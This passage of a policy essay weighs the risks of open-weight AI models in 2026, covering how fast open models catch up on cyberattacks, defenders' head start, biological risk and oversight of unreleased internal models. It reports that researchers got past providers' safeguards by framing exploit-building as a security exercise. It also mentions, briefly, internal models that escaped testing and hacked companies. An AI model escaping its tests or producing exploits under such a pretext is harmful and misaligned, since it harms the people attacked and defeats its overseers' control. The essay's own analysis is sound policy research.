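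These benefits don't show that every capability is safe to release. A hospital that wants to summarise notes privately doesn't need a model that can break into Firefox. A rule that affected only the few most capable models would preserve most of the savings and privacy. Security testing is the main exception because defenders need the same skills as attackers, so the signatories argue that defenders must have comparable models. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells a closed alternative.

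Truth on the Market would keep a mix of open and closed models and rely on the companies that provide access to detect abuse. That protection can be weak. In an Epoch AI experiment, researchers had GLM-5.3 build attacks on Firefox through several providers, including its developer, Z.ai (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They framed the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and none of the providers' safeguards stopped them.

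The Manhattan Institute proposal comes closest to answering the objection about dangerous capabilities. American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around American open models instead of Chinese ones. Models that failed the evaluation would be withheld, so the proposal depends on the same immature tests as the tiers do.

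### Using the lag to prepare

If open models will catch up with closed ones anyway, governments can use the months before they do to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this delay an "adaptation buffer" in 2025, and Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made the general case for adapting society to advanced AI in 2024. Defenders can learn from the best closed models which capabilities criminals will later be able to download, and prepare for them.

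Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview was the first large test of this approach. On 7 April 2026 the company gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. The defenders' head start was therefore about 20 weeks, including Z.ai's voluntary two-week delay.

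It is hard to tell how much the head start achieved. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new harm. So many disclosures of critical flaws followed that people spoke of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

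A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence because it includes both flaws that researchers found and reported and flaws that came to light when someone discovered a criminal's attack. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

Whether the lag is long enough depends on how fast defenders can work:

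| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches a closed one at cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months (AISI, July 2026) |
| A published Firefox fix reaches users in a release | 19 days (median) |
| A company repairs a flaw in its business software | Typically many weeks or months |
| GLM-5.3 turns a published Firefox fix into an attack | 12 hours at best, within a limit of 48 |
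| Society builds defences against a new pandemic virus | Several years at best (Anthropic) |

The 19 days come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which examined 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. A four-month lag is much longer, so defenders who find a flaw in the first week have time to write a fix, release it and wait for users to install it. But Firefox is close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically. A company that takes months to repair its own systems could need the whole lag to fix a single flaw.

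Anyone can read Firefox's code, so a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was before most users have the new version. Ament and colleagues relied on this delay to attack six Firefox versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, and which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, but those failed.

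Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly release and an attacker needed two days to build an exploit, the attacker would be ready first whenever the fix became public more than two days before the release, which is five days out of seven. Shortening the release cycle would help, as would keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Both take work from developers but place no limits on open models. Ament and colleagues recommend both, and don't say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

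Preparation also has to extend beyond the companies with early access to Mythos. Town councils and small hospitals had no such access and had to wait for their suppliers to release fixes. A cheap open model that looks for flaws could be as useful to them as to a criminal. The Next Web cites Cisco's Antares models as an example, which have open weights and search code for vulnerabilities. However, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the claim that openness protects defenders is overstated.

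Governments could also try to lengthen the lag. Amodei wants stricter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, which in his view lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier. According to an article in Just Security, export controls probably can no longer determine who leads in AI, but they may buy time. A few extra months would be useful for preparation.

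### Why biology may differ

A software company can send one repair to hundreds of millions of computers, but somebody has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it, one at a time. Amodei fears that capable models could help attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even if it went as well as America's Covid vaccine programme. A lag of half a year would cover only a small part of that time. The published estimates of 4 to 7 months are for cyberattacks, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

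An Astral Codex Ten post argues for less worry about bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists have been very bad at carrying out attacks. The attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. AI will probably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and the government would then react. The post applies the same reasoning to hacking, and recommends that people worried about AI save their political influence for dangers that would come without warning.

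One weakness in this argument, which the post acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not happen in time to serve as a warning. A median of zero is also weak evidence about the rare attack that kills many people. Another weakness is that released weights can't be recalled. A government that panics after the first attack can stop the next release, but the model that helped the attacker will still be on thousands of computers.

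Restriction is therefore easier to justify for biology than for hacking. It would probably also affect ordinary users less, since filtering training data seems more practical for biology. However, inexpensive fine-tuning can undo the filtering.

### Looking at unreleased models instead

A fifth position is that the debate over open weights distracts from a greater danger. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a forum post from 24 November, argues that the biggest risk is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. According to the post, current open models aren't capable enough to start this process, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power for the necessary research. The post calls for a halt to frontier development, which wouldn't require a ban on open weights. Its author discloses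 working for a company that serves open models.

The events of July support part of the argument. *AISN #78* reports that the models that escaped testing and hacked companies were internal ones from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Concern has also grown inside frontier AI companies, where 1,324 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July that calls for control over the speed of AI development (Willison, 2026).

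Several proposals would make internal models more visible to outsiders. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would limit laboratories to publicly released models for their own research. Using METR's data, Brinton estimates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index.

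These rules would conflict with giving defenders a head start. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, Anthropic couldn't have used Mythos Preview in its own research while only selected defenders had access, which would have pushed the company towards an earlier public release. Competitors could then have started distilling the model sooner. A regulator might avoid this by accepting access for outside testers and defenders as a substitute for public release, though fewer people would be looking for faults.

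Open-weight models would still be dangerous even if governments gave priority to overseeing frontier developers. Criminals can misuse a model that can't improve itself. And if an open-weight model reached the abilities that make today's internal models worrying, thousands of people could run it without the monitoring a frontier developer has. Because closed models are ahead, governments could see this coming, but only if outsiders learn what the internal models can do. A wide and growing gap between internal and public models would strengthen the case for overseeing frontier developers first.

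### Evidence that would change the argument

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of a rare catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for cheaper and freer AI. Much of it concerns facts that researchers could establish:

| Disputed fact | Would support limits on open weights | Would support openness or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains more from open cyber models | Investigators trace a rise in serious breaches to them | Defenders repair many flaws with their help, and breaches don't rise |
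| Whether defenders can use the lag | Most flaws found through early access remain unrepaired when an open model catches up | Users have installed most of the repairs by then |
| Whether Chinese developers would accept limits | One of them keeps weights private after a bad test | They publish on schedule whatever the tests find |
| Whether tests find the worst case | Outsiders get little more out of a published model than its testers did | They often get much more, so a licence would depend on guesswork |
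| Whether AI helps amateurs build biological weapons | Novices with a modified open model do clearly better in laboratory trials | Repeated trials with the newest models find no difference |

The first row may be the quickest to fill in, because criminals have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since 4 November. If breaches rise over the winter, investigators will need to record which model the attackers used. Nobody yet collects such records systematically, so people could see Black October as either the start of a disaster or a sign that defenders were doing their job.
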